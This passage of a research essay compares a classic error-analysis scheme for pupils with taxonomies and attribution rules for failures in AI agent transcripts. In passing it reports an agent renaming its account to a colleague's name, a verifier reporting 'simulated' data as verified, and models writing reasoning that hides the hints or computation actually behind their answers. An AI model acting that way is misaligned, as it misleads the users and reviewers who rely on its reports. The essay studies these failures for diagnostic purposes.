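There seems to be no published agreement figure for Newman's full procedure, with its interviews and first-breakdown rule. Clements reports none for Newman's study, Casey's or his own, although interviewers with a few hours' training assigned thousands of the labels. In the 1996 study, Ellerton and Clements checked every label the interviewers had assigned. This may have made the labels more consistent, but it can't measure agreement because the checking wasn't independent labelling.

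The closest figures come from the Indonesian study, in which the first author coded all the wrong answers and an outside coder coded a random 22% of them. Cohen's kappa was 0.72 for comprehension, 0.73 for transformation, 0.79 for mathematical processing and 0.89 for encoding. Agreement was lowest for comprehension and transformation, the two stages that are hardest to tell apart. The encoding value must be imprecise, because the study found only 51 encoding errors and a 22% sample would contain about 11.

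These are respectable figures, but the task differed from Newman's in several ways. Wijaya and colleagues dropped the reading category and worked from written answers without interviews. They also added the code "unknown" for the roughly 8% of wrong answers that contained too little information to classify. Most importantly, they allowed several codes per answer and calculated a separate kappa for each code. The coders therefore had to agree on whether an answer contained a transformation error, but not on whether transformation was where the pupil first went wrong.

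Raters can reach similar agreement with unordered categories. *MathEDU* (2025) had three experts in mathematics education mark the steps at which students' solutions went wrong and then categorise the errors, using categories that included wrong operation or concept, calculation error, incomplete answer and careless error. Krippendorff's alpha for the categories was 0.78 on 4,048 answers, within the range of the Indonesian kappas. The Indonesian figures alone are therefore not evidence that stages improve agreement. The two studies used different pupils, problems and measures, so the comparison doesn't rule out an effect of order either.

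## What counts as a stage in an agent's run

Newman's stages are kinds of mental work, such as understanding a question or choosing a method. Researchers who study agent failures also sort them by "stage", "phase" or "module", but they use these words for at least four different things. Two reviewers with different meanings in mind can choose different labels even when they agree on what the agent did.

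### Four meanings of "stage"

A stage can be a kind of work, a period of the run, a component of the system or a position in a chain of causes. At step 3 of the cancelled order, the agent read 12/03 as December 3, an error that falls in a different stage under each of these definitions.

| Meaning | What the reviewer has to decide | Answer for step 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of work | What was the agent trying to do? | Interpret a date |
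| Period of the run | When did the error happen? | Midway, after the agent had the data and before it acted |
| Component | Which part of the system made the error? | The language model, not the shop's database |
| Position in a causal chain | What did the error lead to? | It came first and led to the wrong cancellation |

Categories overlap when one list combines several of these meanings. *Exploring Autonomous Agents* (2025) sorts 104 failed runs into task planning, task execution and response generation. These are kinds of work, but they are also used as successive periods of the run, and the execution category covers two components, a code generator and an executor. The kinds of work match the periods only if the agent plans once, at the start. If it changes its plan halfway through, a bad new plan counts as "planning" by kind of work but "execution" by period.

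*AgentDebug* presents the AgentErrorTaxonomy (2025), which divides errors among memory, reflection, planning, action and system-level operations. Component labels appeal to engineers because engineers repair components. One practitioner quoted in *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (2026) liked the taxonomy for showing where in the system failures occur "rather than just describing symptoms". But in many agents, a single language model plans, reflects and chooses actions. "Planning" is then a kind of text the model produces, and an engineer can't replace it separately.

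Categories can also overlap because one failure causes another. *Aegis* (2025), which covers 142 failed runs, labels the first subtask that the agent failed to complete, since later failures may follow from it. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) has separate groups for reasoning, control-flow and action failures, and one chain of events can involve all three. Suppose the harness drops a search result from the model's input, so the agent keeps repeating the search. The cause, the missing result, fits the reasoning category "insufficient context", while the symptom, the repeated search, fits the control-flow category "step loop".

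*Why Agentic Workflows Fail* labels each failure with the stage that introduced the defect if its annotators had evidence of it, and otherwise with the stage where the defect first became visible. This is practical for public bug reports, which often leave out the cause, but it means that the same label may mark where a defect began in one record and where it first appeared in another. The stages also vary widely in scope. "Iterative execution and refinement" includes acting, handling feedback and recovering from errors, and it accounts for 77% of the failures from GitHub, compared with 31% of those from research papers. The scheme's separate capability label recovers some of the lost detail.

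*Agent Planning Benchmark* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses six error types that can overlap, so one plan can carry several labels. The types include goal understanding, which is a kind of work, and hallucination, which is a way of going wrong. Both can apply if an agent invents a requirement and plans around it. Such labels show how often each problem occurs, but not where a plan first went wrong.

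### Newman's stages applied to agents

If "stage" means a kind of work, each of Newman's five stages has a rough equivalent in an agent's run. The examples in this table are invented variations on the cancelled order.

| Newman's stage | Equivalent for an agent | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | Taking in the instruction and other input | In a screenshot of the order list, the agent takes a 3 for an 8 |
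| Comprehension | Working out what the user wants | It takes "latest" to mean the order placed most recently |
| Transformation | Choosing a plan, tool or source | It guesses delivery dates from the order numbers |
| Process skills | Carrying out the plan | It decides on order A but sends the wrong order number |
| Encoding | Reporting the result | It cancels A and tells the customer that it cancelled B |

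Of Newman's stages, comprehension and encoding are the easiest to apply to agents. Reviewers using the checklist in *AgentRx* (2026) state the user's goal and judge whether the agent was pursuing it. This resembles Newman's second request, except that the reviewer answers instead of the solver. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* has a stage for a wrong final answer after correct work, which is close to encoding. Reading, in Newman's narrow sense, is barely relevant when the harness passes text straight to the model, but it matters for agents that work from images.

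The boundary between comprehension and transformation is as uncertain for agents as for pupils. Sun and colleagues had 12 models write complete plans before acting, and a language model judged the results. Depending on the model that wrote them, 0.3% to 7.8% of the plans showed a goal-understanding error, while 16% to 50% violated a constraint. Comprehension errors are common if a violation such as exceeding the user's budget counts as misunderstanding the task, but rare if it counts as bad planning by an agent that understood the budget.

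Other features of agents don't fit Newman's sequence at all. A pupil works from one fixed question, whereas an agent has to understand and use new text after every tool call. Casey saw pupils return to earlier stages during long problems, and agents do this routinely. A reviewer could apply the five stages to each cycle separately, but would then often have to choose, as with the tyre problem, between the error that happened first and the error that belongs to an earlier stage.

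New information also makes the stages harder to tell apart. A test question normally contains everything the pupil needs, but the agent in the cancelled-order example had to request the delivery dates. Its error could be classified as comprehension, because it misunderstood a date, or as process skills, because it understood the customer's instruction and went wrong while carrying it out.

Agents also change things before they give an answer. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in a simulated software company where the agent had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where some code was. It renamed the account it was using to "Alex Turner", sent its question to someone else, and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. A pupil's mistake in the middle of a calculation affects only the answer, but the renamed account was still there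 when the run ended and would have been a problem even if the agent had found the code.

Newman's five stages do not include checking, which is central to *TRACE*, where two of the three failure categories concern monitoring and the evaluation of outcomes. Adding a sixth stage after encoding would not be enough, because agents can check their work at any point. The first-breakdown rule would also hide most failed checks, because it assigns a failure to the earliest error, and a check usually matters only when there is an earlier error to catch.

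The results from Wang, Wen and colleagues fit this explanation. They traced each of 95 failed runs to the earliest fault that contributed to the failure, and only 9 of those faults occurred during verification. Yet in 68 of the runs, the transcript contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and an agent acted on that evidence in only 7. Verification can still be the first stage to fail, for example when an agent stops with half the task undone.

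### Six stages and nine mechanisms

Some recent schemes include checking as a stage and also separate an error's stage from its mechanism. In *Fine-MFA*, Zhao, Gu and colleagues (2026) studied 270 failed runs by multimodal agents, which work from images as well as text. The agent acted in a simulated physical environment in 163 runs and operated a computer through its graphical interface in the other 107. Two annotators found the earliest error that contributed to each failure, then assigned it one of six stages and one of nine primary mechanisms.

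| Stage | Where the error occurs |
|---|---|
| Observation | Acquiring or reading what is available, including images and text |
| Representation | Turning observations into a description or association |
| Internal state | Keeping, retrieving or updating information between steps |
| Reasoning | Drawing conclusions, planning or choosing actions |
| Action | Carrying out an interaction with the environment |
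| Verification | Checking progress or results, or deciding to stop |

| Mechanism | How the error occurs |
|---|---|
| Information omission | The agent leaves out relevant information |
| Misinterpretation | It gets the meaning or value of a fact wrong |
| Wrong association | It attaches information to the wrong object, attribute or relation |
| Stale state | It uses information that is out of date |
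| Conflict resolution error | It reconciles inconsistent information wrongly |
| Task goal misalignment | It pursues something other than the required goal |
| Selection decision error | It chooses an unsuitable option for the right goal |
| Execution deviation | What it does differs from what it intended |
| Verification and termination error | It wrongly judges progress or completion, or stops because of that judgment |

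In Zhao and colleagues' running example, an agent is completing a reimbursement form. The worksheet it sees at step 25 grades one part of the claim B, but at step 26 the agent describes the grade as A. At step 75 it therefore applies a 100% allowance instead of 80%, and at step 83 it enters an inflated amount. The annotators placed the source of the failure at step 26, with representation as the stage and misinterpretation as the mechanism. If the agent had read the B correctly but assigned it to another part of the claim, the mechanism would have been wrong association.

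Separate labels are useful because the same mechanism can need different fixes at different stages. An agent might omit information when it describes a screenshot or when it weighs its options, and a clearer image would help only with the first. Zhao and colleagues also provide questions for deciding between stages that are hard to tell apart. For example, annotators distinguish representation from internal state by asking whether the description was wrong from the start or became outdated later.

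None of the published boundary questions separates observation from representation, the boundary the grade example depends on. Zhao and colleagues classified the error as one of representation because the wrong grade appears in the agent's description. But if the model had already misread the B as an A when it processed the image, the error would belong to observation, and the transcript would be identical.

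The mechanism and stage labels are also not fully independent. An execution deviation usually belongs to the action stage, and a verification and termination error usually belongs to the verification stage. Raters who agree on one of these mechanisms therefore tend to agree on the stage too, so good agreement on both labels is weaker evidence than it seems.

### A stage for every part of the run

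Fine-MFA gives each run one source stage, so its labels can show how many failures began in reasoning but not how often reasoning goes wrong. Calculating that rate also requires knowing how much reasoning went right. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) makes this possible by labelling successful work as well as errors.

They collected 2,790 transcripts from agents that search for sources and combine what they find into an answer. The transcripts came from 465 tasks, each attempted with three models and two agent frameworks. The team divided each transcript into spans, which are runs of neighbouring steps with one local purpose, such as finding a date. Every span then received one of eight stages:

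- **Planning:** breaking down the task or deciding what information to collect.
- **Retrieval:** searching, browsing and listing candidates.
- **Source verification:** checking that a source is reliable and supports the claim.
- **Extraction:** taking names, dates or values from the evidence.
- **Computation:** calculating, counting or comparing numbers.
- **Decision:** comparing candidates and settling on one.
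- **Reflection and recovery:** noticing a conflict or abandoning a failed approach.
- **Finalization:** producing the final answer or report.

Only spans with an error also received a fault, from a list of 18 that describe why a span was wrong. To make the list, Wang, Feng and colleagues used three language models to generate free-form explanations of the errors, grouped 4,631 short reasons into candidate types, and revised the types by hand. The final faults fall into six families: constraints, search, evidence, entity identification, information processing and control of the process.

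Because every span has a stage, the error rate for a stage is the share of its spans that contain errors. Retrieval was the most common stage, but only 2.9% of its spans contained errors, compared with 60.5% for decision and 51.8% for finalization. A count of errors alone could have made retrieval look much more error-prone than it was.

However, these rates don't show where errors begin, because the annotators marked a span as an error if it introduced a mistaken or unsupported judgment or relied on one from an earlier span. In one transcript, an agent had to find a snooker match that met a list of conditions. It settled on the wrong match early, later used a fact about the winner to satisfy a condition about the loser, and finished without reconsidering its choice. The annotators marked four of the eight spans as errors, including the last.

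Suppose, for example, that 100 runs each have ten retrieval spans and one finalization span. In 20 runs, the agent accepts a false claim in one retrieval span and repeats it in the answer. In another 4, the retrieval is sound but the agent introduces an error in the answer. The error rate per span is 2% for retrieval (20 of 1,000) and 24% for finalization (24 of 100), although 20 of the 24 faulty runs went wrong in retrieval. Of the 80 runs that reached finalization without an error, only 4 (5%) went wrong there.

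The annotators did not count failed searches or tentative guesses as errors, which also keeps the error rate for the retrieval stage low. This is reasonable, since good researchers also follow leads that come to nothing. But an agent commits to a claim mainly when it decides or answers, so those stages were likely to have higher error rates under this definition.

At least one span contained an error in 97.3% of failed runs and 36.9% of successful ones. A reviewer who reads only failed runs will overestimate how reliably a given error leads to failure.

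### Phases crossed with domains

Wang, Wen and colleagues record what the agent was doing when a fault arose, which they call the phase, and what the fault affected, which they call the state domain. Their phases can apply to one agent or a team of agents, and explicitly describe roles rather than the order of events. The table shows where the 95 failures began.

| Phase | Work done in it | Failures that began here | Of these, in task and knowledge state |
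|---|---|---|---|
| Scope and authorize | Setting the goal, limits and permissions | 13 | 2 |
| Deliberate and decompose | Choosing or revising a plan | 24 | 24 |
| Dispatch and execute | Issuing and running an operation | 34 | 26 |
| Observe and integrate | Interpreting a result | 10 | 9 |
| Verify and decide | Judging validity, progress or completion | 9 | 5 |
| Recover and escalate | Retrying, replanning or transferring control | 4 | 4 |
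| Terminate and hand off | Delivering the result | 1 | 1 |
| **Total** | | **95** | **71** |

An eighth phase, audit and govern, covers the later review of incidents, but no failures began in it. "Task and knowledge state" is one of six domains and includes goals, plans, evidence and memory. Of the other 24 failures, 11 began in the coordination between agents, 10 in the interface to tools, 2 in the external environment and 1 in the model or its computing resources. None began in the sixth domain, human and organisational control.

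Because 71 of the 95 failures fall in one domain, the domain label distinguishes few of them. Two raters who assigned domains at random at these rates would agree on about 58% of the runs, compared with 23% for phases. The concentration may reflect the tasks as much as the agents. These runs involved questions and programming problems in closed environments, and in 92 of them the agent never acted on a shared or outside system. Failures by agents that cancel orders or send payments could be spread more widely across domains.

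Claude, Anthropic's language model, labeled each transcript following a written protocol. Wang, Wen and colleagues report no measure of agreement between human annotators, so it is uncertain whether people would assign the same phases and domains.

They also labelled the kind of fault separately. Wrong decisions despite adequate information made up 42%, fabrications 26%, and misread or ignored observations 11%. This label is close to what Zhao and colleagues call a mechanism. It is useful because a symptom is a poor guide to repair. For example, 44 runs fitted "incorrect verification", a category from the existing MAST list of failure modes, but they had five different kinds of fault.

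Wang, Wen and colleagues, like Zhao and colleagues, look for the earliest relevant error by its position in the transcript and only then name its stage. Unlike Newman, they do not use the order of their stages, so it cannot conflict with the order of events. But this means the stage label is not used to choose between errors, so any gain in agreement on the responsible step would have to come from the rule of picking the earliest relevant error.

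### The cancelled order under each scheme

These are plausible labels for the cancelled order, assuming the date error at step 3 caused the failure.

| Scheme | Label for step 3 | Treatment of the later steps |
|---|---|---|
| Newman | Comprehension or process skills | No stage covers the contradiction that the agent missed |
| AgentErrorTaxonomy | Planning, for want of a closer match | Reflection could cover the missed contradiction |
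| Fine-MFA | Representation; misinterpretation | The wrong cancellation and final message are consequences of the source error |
| Deep-research scheme | Extraction or decision; "extraction parsing error" | Steps 4 and 5 are errors too, but no stage covers the cancellation itself |
| Phase-by-domain scheme | Observe and integrate; task and knowledge state | The contradiction counts as evidence that the agent never mentioned |

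Reviewers who agree on which step is responsible for a failure can still disagree about its stage when the step contains more than one unit of work. At step 3, the agent converts two dates and concludes that B is the later order. Under the deep-research scheme, one reviewer might decide that the purpose of this span is to extract dates, and another that it is to choose an order. Splitting step 3 into two entries would remove the disagreement, because the conversion was wrong and the comparison that followed was correct.

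The deep-research scheme has no stage for cancelling an order because its agents only gather information. An organisation therefore needs to check a list of stages against what its own agents do before adopting it.

### What shows that a stage succeeded

To say where a run first broke down, a reviewer has to decide that the earlier work was sound. A transcript provides stronger evidence about some kinds of work than others. A tool call shows which order number the agent sent, and its result shows how the shop's system responded. Recorded reasoning is weaker evidence, because it may not reflect how the model reached its decision.

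Researchers call recorded reasoning faithful if it correctly describes the process that produced the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) requires the text to identify all the causally important factors and how they relate. It warns that reasoning can persuade a reader without meeting this standard. This is a particular risk in transcript review, where a fluent explanation can look like proof that the agent understood the task.

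One common test puts a hint about the answer in the prompt. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) recounts that models often follow the hint without mentioning it in their reasoning. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) reviews experiments in which even models trained to reason at length acknowledged relying on a hint less than 20% of the time. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) cites more direct evidence from Anthropic, whose researchers traced computations inside Claude 3.5 Haiku. In some cases, the model produced a plausible argument for an answer it had been given, but the argument did not match the computation behind its output.

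According to work cited in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a model may leave out an influential cue because it has a limited budget for writing its reasoning, so the text is incomplete rather than unfaithful. A reviewer can still use what incomplete reasoning contains to support a label, but a constraint's absence from the text doesn't prove that the agent overlooked it. If the reasoning is invented, neither its contents nor its omissions are safe evidence.

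Recorded reasoning is more useful when the model depends on it. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* cites two studies which found that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task well. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* tests this by inserting errors into the reasoning and measuring their effect on what follows. It finds that the reasoning's role varies with the difficulty of the task. A long calculation written out step by step may therefore be better evidence than a sentence explaining an easy choice.

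*Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) finds that the main gap is between agents' reasoning and the conclusions they draw from it. The agents generally carried out the decisions they stated, but those decisions did not always follow from their reasoning. A reviewer should therefore check the conclusion separately from the reasoning.

In the cancelled order, the recorded reasoning contains the wrong dates, so the model most likely misread them. But it could have chosen B for another reason, such as its place at the end of the list, and then written dates that justified the choice. Both explanations would produce the same cancellation, but a reviewer could test them by running the task several times with the months spelled out, then with the orders listed in reverse.

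Other stages leave different evidence. Searches that make sense only under the right interpretation of the user's goal are better evidence that the agent understood it than a restatement of the goal. An agent's claim to have checked something needs a matching tool call and a result that supports the claim. Wang, Wen and colleagues found a verifier that noted that some gyms' distances were "simulated" and still reported those gyms as verified. Text alone may not be enough. In 145 of the 270 runs that Zhao and colleagues studied, annotators needed an image to establish at least one critical fact about the failure.

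Newman's rule is therefore hardest to apply to understanding the task and choosing a method, the stages where it matters most. The reviewer has to judge both sound before assigning a failure to any later stage, but the only evidence may be the agent's own account. Carrying out the method and reporting the result usually leave tool calls, results and messages that the reviewer can compare.

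## Which error counts: the first, the consequential or the decisive one

Most failed runs contain more than one error, so a reviewer who has to name the responsible step or stage needs a rule for choosing among them. Reviewers could record any of these:

- **First error:** the earliest step at which the agent did something wrong, whether or not it mattered.
- **Earliest consequential error:** the first error that contributed to the final failure, ignoring errors that the agent later put right.
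- **Decisive error:** an error whose correction would have turned the failed run into a success.

The first, consequential and decisive errors can all be the same step. In the original cancelled-order example, the agent misread the dates at step 3. This was its first error, it led to the wrong cancellation, and correcting it would have prevented the harm. In a slightly longer version of the run, the three errors are different steps.

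| Step | What the transcript records |
|---|---|
| 1 | The customer's instruction: cancel whichever order arrives latest |
| 2 | The agent opens the account of another customer with the same surname |
| 3 | It notices the wrong address and opens the right account, which lists orders A and B |
| 4 | It opens order A, due 03/04, and notes that A arrives on March 4 |
| 5 | It opens order B, due 12/03, and notes that B arrives on December 3 |
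| 6 | It cancels B |
| 7 | It tells the customer that it has cancelled the order that arrives latest |

The first error is at step 2, but it did not affect the outcome because the agent switched accounts. The earliest consequential error is at step 4, where the agent misread A's due date, which it then used to compare the orders. Correcting step 4 alone would not have changed the outcome if the agent had still misread B's date at step 5, because B would have seemed due on 3 December, after A on 3 April. Correcting step 5 alone would not have helped either, because B, due on 12 March, would still have seemed later than A, misread as due on 4 March. The decisive error is at step 6, where cancelling A would have given the customer the right result despite both misreadings.

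### Why long runs are harder than one-step problems

Newman's interviewers rarely had to choose which error to count, because a one-step problem calls for a single operation and their requests followed the order of the work. The choice was less simple for Casey's multi-step problems, where wrong answers often resulted from several errors.

Agents' runs are longer still, and agents often recover from their mistakes. In *TRAJDEBUG*, Qi, Yin and colleagues (2026) examined 50 failed runs totaling 1,373 steps. They counted an error only if three annotators all marked it, and still found 381, or 7.6 per run. One error in each run was already labeled as the critical one. Of the other 331, the agent later repaired 205 (62%), while 104 (31%) persisted to the end. The remaining 22, such as a miscount of search results that the agent never used, were not repaired but made no difference. The annotators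 often disagreed about what happened to an error, so these shares are approximate. Even so, a reviewer who always recorded the first error would risk recording many that the agent later repaired.

One of their cases is a 49-step run in which an airline customer with a $200 budget asks for several changes to a booking. At step 9 the agent ignores the departure times the customer wanted, but it soon finds a suitable flight anyway. At step 13 it leaves a $30 insurance fee out of its calculations. At step 25 it offers to upgrade only the outbound flight to business class, although the airline requires one cabin class for the whole booking. Its attempts to pay for this upgrade fail, and it eventually hands the customer over to a human.

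The annotators chose step 25. Qi and colleagues argue that even choosing the earliest unrepaired or consequential error would fail here, because that would be step 13. Correcting the fee would have left the impossible upgrade in place.

Loops also make errors hard to count. At steps 39 and 43 of the same run, the agent retried a gift card that had already failed. A reviewer could count two errors, one repeated error, or no new error, since both attempts followed from step 25. Qi and colleagues group mistakes that violate the same instruction or fact and date the group from the first mistake.

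When several agents work together, an error can pass from one to another. *DeFA* (2026) describes a run in which one agent retrieves a table of film rankings at step 12, another uses it to compare two rankings at step 16, and the resulting count appears at step 19. The benchmark's annotators blamed step 16. If the table had been incomplete, they would have had to choose between the agent that retrieved it and the agent that used it without checking.

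Some systems also abandon one attempt and start another in the same session. Each attempt can fail for its own reason, so *DoVer* (2025) calls blaming a single step for the whole session's failure "intrinsically ambiguous". Reviewers can avoid this by labelling each attempt separately, but they then need a rule for which attempt to count.

### Reading forward

The most direct procedure is to read the transcript from the start and check each step for a mistake. A reviewer looking for the first error can stop on finding one. To find the earliest consequential error, the reviewer has to read on and check whether the agent repaired the mistake and whether anything later depended on it.

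Both searches require a definition of an error. Qi and colleagues let annotators mark a step only if it conflicted with something they could cite, such as an instruction, an earlier result or the agent's own words. *TrajAudit* (Wang, Xie and Huo, 2026), a study of coding agents, counts an error only once the agent has settled on a flawed direction. If an agent considers a wrong explanation at step 10 and adopts it at step 30, the study's annotators would record step 30.

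Reviewers also need to separate the step where an error becomes visible from the step where it began. In *Lost in Recovery* (2026), on agents that operate a computer through its screen, the task is to find the earlier step to which an agent should return once an error has become visible. The instructions describe this step both as the point just before the critical mistake and as the earliest point at which the agent left the best path to its goal, but these can be different steps. In the longer cancelled order, the agent left the best path at step 2, but the misreadings that led to the wrong cancellation began at step 4.

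### Tracing backward from the failure

A reviewer can also start from the failure and work back. Li, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *CodeTracer*, labelled failed runs by coding agents in this way, with the output of a failed test as the starting point. Their annotators followed this procedure:

1. Find the step whose action or output produced the observed error.
2. Ask which earlier decision led to that step.
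3. Repeat until the preceding steps contain no error, or until the cause has nothing to do with the agent's earlier decisions.

The annotators recorded the earliest unsound decision in the chain that led to the failure. Suppose a test fails because of code the agent wrote at step 40. The agent edited that file because it had concluded at step 22 that the bug was there, despite an error message pointing elsewhere. If everything before step 22 was sound, the annotators would record step 22.

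This procedure skips many repaired errors. In the longer cancelled order example, a reviewer who works backward from the wrong cancellation never reaches the wrong account at step 2, because the cancellation didn't depend on it. The chain splits where the agent compares the dates, because it used its notes from both step 4 and step 5. The rule is to take the earliest decision, so the reviewer records step 4.

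Other tie-breaking rules give different answers. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026) includes several in its instructions to a language model. One favours the earliest step when wrong data has spread through the run, and another favours the first point that blocked recovery. In the longer cancelled order, the first rule gives step 4, where the wrong data began to spread. The second gives step 6, because the agent could still have reread the dates until it cancelled the order. A codebook with several tie-breaking rules therefore has to state which takes priority.

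Missing checks are hard to find by tracing backward because an action the agent never took leaves no output to follow. A reviewer who thinks the agent should have looked up the shop's date format has to notice that no step did so.

Unlike many reviewers, the CodeTracer annotators had the reference solution, could inspect the agent's environment, and saw every agent's attempt at the same task. They treated an ambiguous step, such as a partly correct repair, as incorrect. They held a failure with an external cause against the agent only if the agent could have avoided the problem. If several stages contained such errors, they assigned the failure to the earliest stage. Each return to a stage formed a new block, so "earliest" seems to mean earliest in the run. That would avoid the conflict in the tyre problem between the order of events and the order of the stages.

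Reviewers who start from the failure may also stop before they reach its cause. The TrajAudit tool uses the failed test to form a preliminary diagnosis, then has a language model search the transcript for the cause. When the tool named the wrong step, it picked one that came too late in 81% of cases, with an average delay of 14.5 steps. Its accuracy was 19% to 26% when the error lay in the first fifth of the run, compared with 54% to 57% for errors near the middle. Wang, Xie and Huo explain that an agent may adopt a flawed plan before it changes any code, and its later steps are all consistent with that plan, so the transcript has no visible turning point.

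### Replaying a run with a corrected step

A reviewer who names a decisive error makes a claim about what would have happened without it. Replay tests this claim by restoring the run to the point before the chosen step, correcting that step and letting the agent continue.

Wang, Xie and Huo take their formal definition of a decisive error from Who&When, a 2025 benchmark of 184 failed runs. Let Z(τ) be 1 if run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds. Step *t* of a failed run τ is decisive if replacing it with some alternative step, with all the earlier steps unchanged, produces a new run τ′ with Z(τ′) = 0. Several steps may qualify, so annotators record the earliest.

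This definition doesn't specify how well the agent performs after the correction. Qi and colleagues assume that the rest of the run goes correctly. On that assumption, step 4 in the longer cancelled-order example is decisive after all, because an agent that made no further mistakes would read the second date correctly. Even opening the wrong account at step 2 would count as decisive. Their guidelines avoid this result by separately excluding errors that the agent later corrected. In a real replay, however, the same agent continues and may repeat the next mistake.

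To build their benchmark, Wang, Xie and Huo began with 500 runs by four coding agents. They removed runs with ambiguous task descriptions, leaving 412, then runs whose tests checked requirements the description did not mention, leaving 364. Finally, they kept only the 102 runs with exactly one failing test, because several failing tests might reflect several unrelated errors.

Two experienced developers independently labelled the earliest decisive error in all 102 runs, which averaged about 52 steps. Cohen's kappa was 0.78. A third expert helped settle disagreements the two could not resolve.

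The team then tested a random sample of 30 labels by replay. For each run, the annotators corrected the chosen step, which could be a diagnosis, a plan or a code edit, without consulting the reference solution. The agent resumed from the corrected step, and all 30 runs succeeded.

The 30 successes in 30 attempts are good evidence that the annotators could find steps where a correction would work. The 95% confidence interval for the success rate is 88% to 100%. But the result applies to a favourable selection of runs, since the last filter removed 262 of 364. The corrections may also have helped the agent substantially, because a correct plan can contain much of the solution. The team reports no reruns with the original step left in place, so some of the agents might have succeeded on a second try without correction.

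*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) includes this control. Its agents issue refunds, cancel orders and handle product recalls in a simulated online shop. A language model reads a failed run and proposes one replacement action. The original agent then continues five times from the replacement and five times from its original action, and the score is the difference between the two success rates. To stop the model from passing advice to the agent, the software discards explanatory text in the replacement action and shortens other text.

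As a control, Canale and Soulis reran the original action at randomly chosen steps, and 27.7% of the continuations succeeded, even though they had selected failures that the agent seldom escaped when restarted at its first irreversible action. A single successful replay without a control may therefore be luck.

### What a successful replay shows

A controlled replay can show that changing a step was enough to rescue the run, but not that this was the only change that would have worked. Canale and Soulis give the example of an agent that skips the refund policy at step 5 and issues the wrong refund at step 40. A reviewer could rescue the run either by making the agent read the policy at step 5 or by entering the right amount at step 40.

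Their experiment produced a real case of this. A 44-step run failed because the agent's email to a customer about compensation was missing or incomplete. Nine of 13 models proposed a new email at step 43. The agent then succeeded in four or five of its five attempts, compared with one in five for the original action. Two other models had the agent look up an order at step 34. It then succeeded in three of five attempts, compared with none for the original action. These are small samples, but they suggest that the run could have been rescued at either step.

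Whether a replay succeeds also depends on the correction. Another model chose step 34 but had the agent look up a different order, and only one attempt in five succeeded. A failed replay may therefore mean the reviewer picked the right step but the wrong correction.

The replaced step doesn't have to contain an error. At step 3 of the longer cancelled order, the agent opened the right account. If it had first read a help page on the shop's date format, it might have interpreted both dates correctly. Step 3 would then meet the formal definition, which requires only that some alternative would have led to success. Reviewers have to establish separately that the agent made an error at that step.

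If a replay still fails after a step is corrected, that also doesn't prove the step was harmless. In the cancelled-order example, correcting step 4 alone doesn't prevent the failure, because the misreading at step 5 is enough to produce the same choice. Yeh, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* that testing a single correction misses such combinations. They add that annotators usually can't verify a decisive error, because they have no ideal replacement action and no way to regenerate the rest of the run.

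Yeh and colleagues instead label every step that was wrong given what came before, that the agent did not correct, and that contributed to the failure. For the longer cancelled order, this set would include at least steps 4, 5 and 6. A set describes the failure more fully, but annotators still have to judge which steps contributed to it. A team that wants to count each failure under one stage would also need a rule for choosing one step from the set.

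### When experts disagree about the error

Some researchers reject the idea that each failure has one responsible step. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) makes the most detailed case for this view. For its benchmark, MP-Bench, three experts independently read 289 logs from systems of cooperating agents. They marked each step as failure-inducing or not, explained their reasons and described what the agent should have done.

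The three experts disagreed in up to about 60% of cases. Of the steps that at least one expert flagged, all three flagged 16.2%, exactly two flagged 27.8%, and only one flagged 56.1%. An average pair therefore disagreed on about 56% of these steps, so the 60% figure seems to refer to flagged steps rather than whole runs.

The disagreement between analysts comes from different views of a correct strategy, according to In and colleagues. In their example, one analyst expects the agents to search the web first and would mark the decision to write code as an error. Another finds it acceptable to start by writing code and would look for a later error.

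One proposal is to rank steps by the share of raters who flag them. Suppose three reviewers read the longer cancelled order. One flags steps 4, 5 and 6, another flags steps 4 and 6, and the third flags steps 6 and 7. Step 6 ranks first with three votes, step 4 second with two, and steps 5 and 7 tie with one each. Developers would start with the errors that everyone recognises, and the disagreements would remain on record.

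However, a vote measures how many reviewers recognise an error, which may differ from how much the error contributed to the failure. A false final message is easy to spot, but only one careful reader may notice the early misreading that led to it. Ranking also takes a lot of time. The three experts spent about 346 hours on the 289 logs, and an incident review may have only one reader.

The design of MP-Bench also limits what the disagreement between its experts can show. Under the written instructions, the experts had to judge whether every action was correct and mark every occurrence of a repeated failure, but they had no rule for choosing one error. If an agent repeats a questionable search ten times and only one expert objects to it, that one difference of opinion counts as ten disagreements. Two experts could also differ on many steps and still agree on the earliest consequential error.

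A fixed rule can settle which step to record even when several answers are reasonable. Qi and colleagues told their annotators to choose the earliest mistake responsible for the failure, ignoring any that the agent had corrected. On 400 customer-service runs, pairs of annotators chose the same step 91% of the time. However, the annotators had seen details of the failure and three language models' suggestions, which may have made them more likely to agree.

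The rule worked less well on long coding runs. In 24 of 110, no two of the three annotators chose the same step. The team dropped those runs from its benchmark, as Wang, Xie and Huo had dropped runs with several failing tests. Published benchmarks can therefore make failures with one clear answer seem more common than they are. Language models also disagree. In *ReCast* (2026), three models all agreed on the responsible step in only 766 of 1,496 failed runs.

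Raters can use a rule about order to choose between errors they already recognise, but not to decide whether writing code first was an error. For that, the codebook needs to define an acceptable strategy. The requirement to cite a conflict with an instruction or an earlier result would help. If the task didn't call for a web search, neither analyst could mark writing code first as an error just because they preferred another approach.

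The choice of rule still depends on what the labels are for. In the longer cancelled-order example, labelling the earliest consequential error draws attention to how the agent read the dates, while labelling the decisive error shows when a check could still have prevented the cancellation.

### Is a stage easier to record than a step?

Raters who choose different steps may still name the same stage. If one records step 4 of the longer cancelled order and another records step 5, both blame a misread date, and their stage labels will probably match. This suggests raters should agree more often on stages than on steps.

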